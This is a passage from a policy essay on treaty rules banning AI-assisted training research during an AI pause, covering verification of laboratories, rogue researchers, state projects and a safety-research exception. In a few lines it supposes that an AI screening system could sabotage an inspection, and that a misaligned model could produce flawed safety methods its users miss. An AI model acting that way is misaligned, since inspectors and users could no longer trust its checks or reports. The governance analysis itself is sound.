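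The pipeline rule would close that loophole and spare the hospital, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the user knew. Users could also divide the work into innocent-looking requests, such as one for a program that copies files between machines and another for a program that restarts a job after a crash. Only someone who saw all the requests would recognise that they made up a training pipeline.

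A treaty could apply the software rule to declared laboratories and the pipeline rule to everyone else. The laboratories have the staff and archives to finish a pipeline, and inspectors can examine their code. Both rules would also have to cover output that a model wrote before the ban, such as instructions for rebuilding the entire training system. Negotiators would have to decide how much help counts as assistance, since many code editors now use a model to complete each line. A laboratory could turn this feature off for training code, whereas a small exemption would lead to arguments about its limits.

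### Bills on self-improving AI

The closest proposals in national politics concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that Democratic congressman Ro Khanna planned to introduce. It would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory, and employees who disabled logging or other safeguards could face criminal charges. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*.

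Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants to ban AI-assisted training research only when it is fully autonomous, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. This ban would miss reconstruction work, because a violator's engineers would direct the agents. It would also leave current practice largely untouched. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also finds that laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, so a regulator would have trouble telling whether a ban had changed anything.

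The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is broader. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new department had set safety rules. The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. That provision might apply to a retained model with research ability, but it is based on a system's capabilities rather than its use. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law.

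Under the Sanders bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes a "corporate death penalty" that would force a company to dissolve. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, notes that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI.

Amodei's waiting period is closer to a rule on assistance. He includes such "speed limits" among five principles for legislation. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's 14-day version could still give negotiators some practical experience, because the company has to decide which everyday tasks count as improving a later model, and a treaty would have to make a similar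 distinction.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, suggests considering limits on publishing training algorithms and "runtime improvements", which make existing models more useful without further training. Such limits would leave violators with less new material to give a model, but would not affect anything already published.

### Checking declared laboratories

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify or enforce a ban on AI research. He considers three kinds of violator: established laboratories, rogue researchers and secret state projects. Laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are the easiest to check because they generally obey the law and inspectors know where they are.

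A laboratory could have an AI system screen all its code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. Scher points out that inspectors would have to confirm that the screening covered everything, and that the AI system might be incompetent, easy to fool or inclined to sabotage the check. The system would also need to understand training research, so the ban would have to exempt it.

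If the rules ban models but not people from doing training research, code review can detect a training program but may not show whether a model or an engineer wrote it. Inspectors would also need records of how staff used models, which supervised custody could provide. Resident auditors could ask engineers to explain code they claimed to have written. Scher also suggests that several employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. These statements would cost little, but he expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

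Inspectors could also review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for new methods. This would stop someone from inventing a method on a hidden cluster and then using it in a large declared data centre. But Scher's version allows methods that were already known, so a violator could rebuild a published method from 2026 and pass the review. The approved list in the MIRI draft would work better if the parties left the most dangerous known methods off it. Under either system, inspectors would probably see a recovered trade secret as new and ask about it.

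Reviewing methods before use would have some precedent at the companies. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic assesses the safety of significant algorithmic advances before including them in training. Inspectors could also test newly trained models for unexpectedly strong results. Scher thinks such results could justify an investigation but not prove a violation.

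### Rogue researchers and secret state projects

Most researchers would probably stop if their work became a crime, and investors would withdraw. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

If the estimate is right, models would have to make the remaining researchers 10 to 100 times as productive to restore the previous level of effort. METR found that AI help nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic, which is a far smaller gain. But reconstruction does not need the field's full former effort. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 people, so one per cent would be 50, which could be enough for a state project with good models.

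Researchers who break the ban for ideological reasons may publish their results or organise events, which makes them easier to find. Police could also pose as recruiters for an illegal project or as sellers of chips. Someone working alone with an open-weight model leaves fewer traces. Scher expects poorly resourced researchers to make progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach to AI. That expectation could be less reliable if they use retained models.

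For secret state projects, Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective checks. He suggests copying a US financial regulator that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. The MIRI draft would make any non-disclosure agreement unenforceable against informants. International judges could authorise searches for notes and experiment records. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly allows inspections of any facility at short notice, though no member has yet requested one.

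Many of these checks work because AI research needs scarce experts. Governments can interview them, notice when they change jobs and encourage them to report violations. Suppose each participant has a 2% chance of reporting a project in any year. The chance that someone reports a 100-person project within two years would be about 98%. If retained models allowed ten people to do the same work, that chance would fall to about 33%.

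Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once models can replace the experts, because violators could use the centres to run both the experiments and the models that design them. Automation helps inspectors in one way, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people, but inspectors can monitor only the systems they know about.

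A separate rule on AI assistance could still help informants recognize violations. An engineer may be unsure whether a training method counts as restricted research, but will usually know whether AI agents are writing the training code.

### An exception for safety research

Although Article VIII does not restrict safety research as such, the software rule would forbid AI help with any safety project that trains a general-purpose model, and the research rule would forbid AI help in controlled research. Both rules could slow the alignment research that has to succeed before the pause can end. If models could shorten that work, a complete ban on their help would make the pause longer and give states more reason to leave it.

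AI companies hope to automate alignment research. This was the goal of OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team and is a major focus of Anthropic's alignment researchers. Scher and colleagues warn against relying on this plan. They think early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that building stronger ones would increase the danger. A weaker system might also be misaligned, and users might not be able to get honest work from it.

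These objections are mainly to the idea that automation would make a short pause sufficient. They are less persuasive against using retained models as assistants during a long pause, since nobody would have to build a stronger system and people would have years to check the results. The concern about dishonest work still applies, because a model might produce a safety method with flaws that its users miss.

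The more serious objection to an exception is that safety research and capability research use many of the same skills. According to Mathur, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from its pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams. An AI agent could switch between the two kinds of work just as easily. Some results also serve both purposes. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback to make models follow people's intentions, and it became a standard way to make commercial chatbots more useful.

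Safety research overlaps less with capabilities research when it leaves the model's weights unchanged. An agent can search for prompts that make a finished model misbehave, or trace how the model reached an answer, without writing a training program. Some of these findings could still suggest better designs, but they would not give a violator a working training pipeline. Teaching a model to be honest, however, requires much of the same software as teaching it to write code. The treaty could allow AI help with projects that don't change the weights, but require approval for each project that trains a model.

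Scher suggests pre-registration as one way to supervise permitted research. Researchers would submit their plans before starting, and reviewers would reject those likely to lead to restricted work. For an AI-assisted safety project, the plan could name the model, the training method, the maximum computation across all runs and the results that would justify stopping. A researcher who departed from the plan could not easily claim it was an accident. Scher acknowledges that reviewers may struggle to predict what a project will lead to. Medical research reviews are also slow, although he thinks automation could speed up reviews of AI research.

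Other terms could limit the damage from a poor decision by requiring researchers to work inside a custody facility, keep the agents' code there and submit their results for review before publication. Publication matters because a safety method helps little if developers elsewhere cannot adopt it. Reviewers could release a description of the method and evidence that it works while withholding the training software. Other researchers who could not reproduce the result from that description could repeat the experiment in the same facility.

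These terms would exclude many independent researchers, who have no access to a custody facility. They would also give established laboratories an incentive to describe capability research as safety research. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raised a similar concern about Amodei's proposals, which they fear would let dangerous development continue with official approval. Joint teams of American and Chinese researchers could make deception harder, because each side would have experts who understood the work. However, both countries would also gain any useful training methods the project produced.

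### Research freedom and surveillance

A ban on AI assistance is less restrictive than a ban on the research itself, since people could still read, think and write their own programs. But many researchers now use models for ordinary work, and the ban would leave them less productive than colleagues in other fields. It would probably hurt small university groups most, because they have fewer engineers to take over the work AI agents do now.

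A ban would also face legal objections. The United States has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside government. Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. The government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works, before the Supreme Court could rule. US export rules also restricted the private development of cryptography until 1996. Scientists sometimes accept limits voluntarily, as in 1975, when a conference at Asilomar discouraged certain dangerous genetic experiments. Voluntary limits would be easier to defend in court but would not bind the states most likely to break a pause.

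Enforcing the ban could be more intrusive than the ban itself. Scher considers monitoring software on researchers' work computers and secured offices where personal devices are not allowed. He warns that governments might misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Monitoring only AI systems would not avoid this risk, because their records include everything people ask them.

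Scher and colleagues reply that continuing to build superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might control it. Only people who share their view of where AI development is heading have this reason to accept some surveillance, and it does not justify every measure. They recommend narrow legal powers, shared control between countries and transparency.

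Unclear rules could discourage lawful work even where nobody monitors it. Under the draft, researchers can ask the Research Controls division whether a project is restricted. Treating a project as permitted if the division misses a short deadline would reduce the harm from delays, but it would also let some restricted projects through whenever the division had more requests than it could handle.
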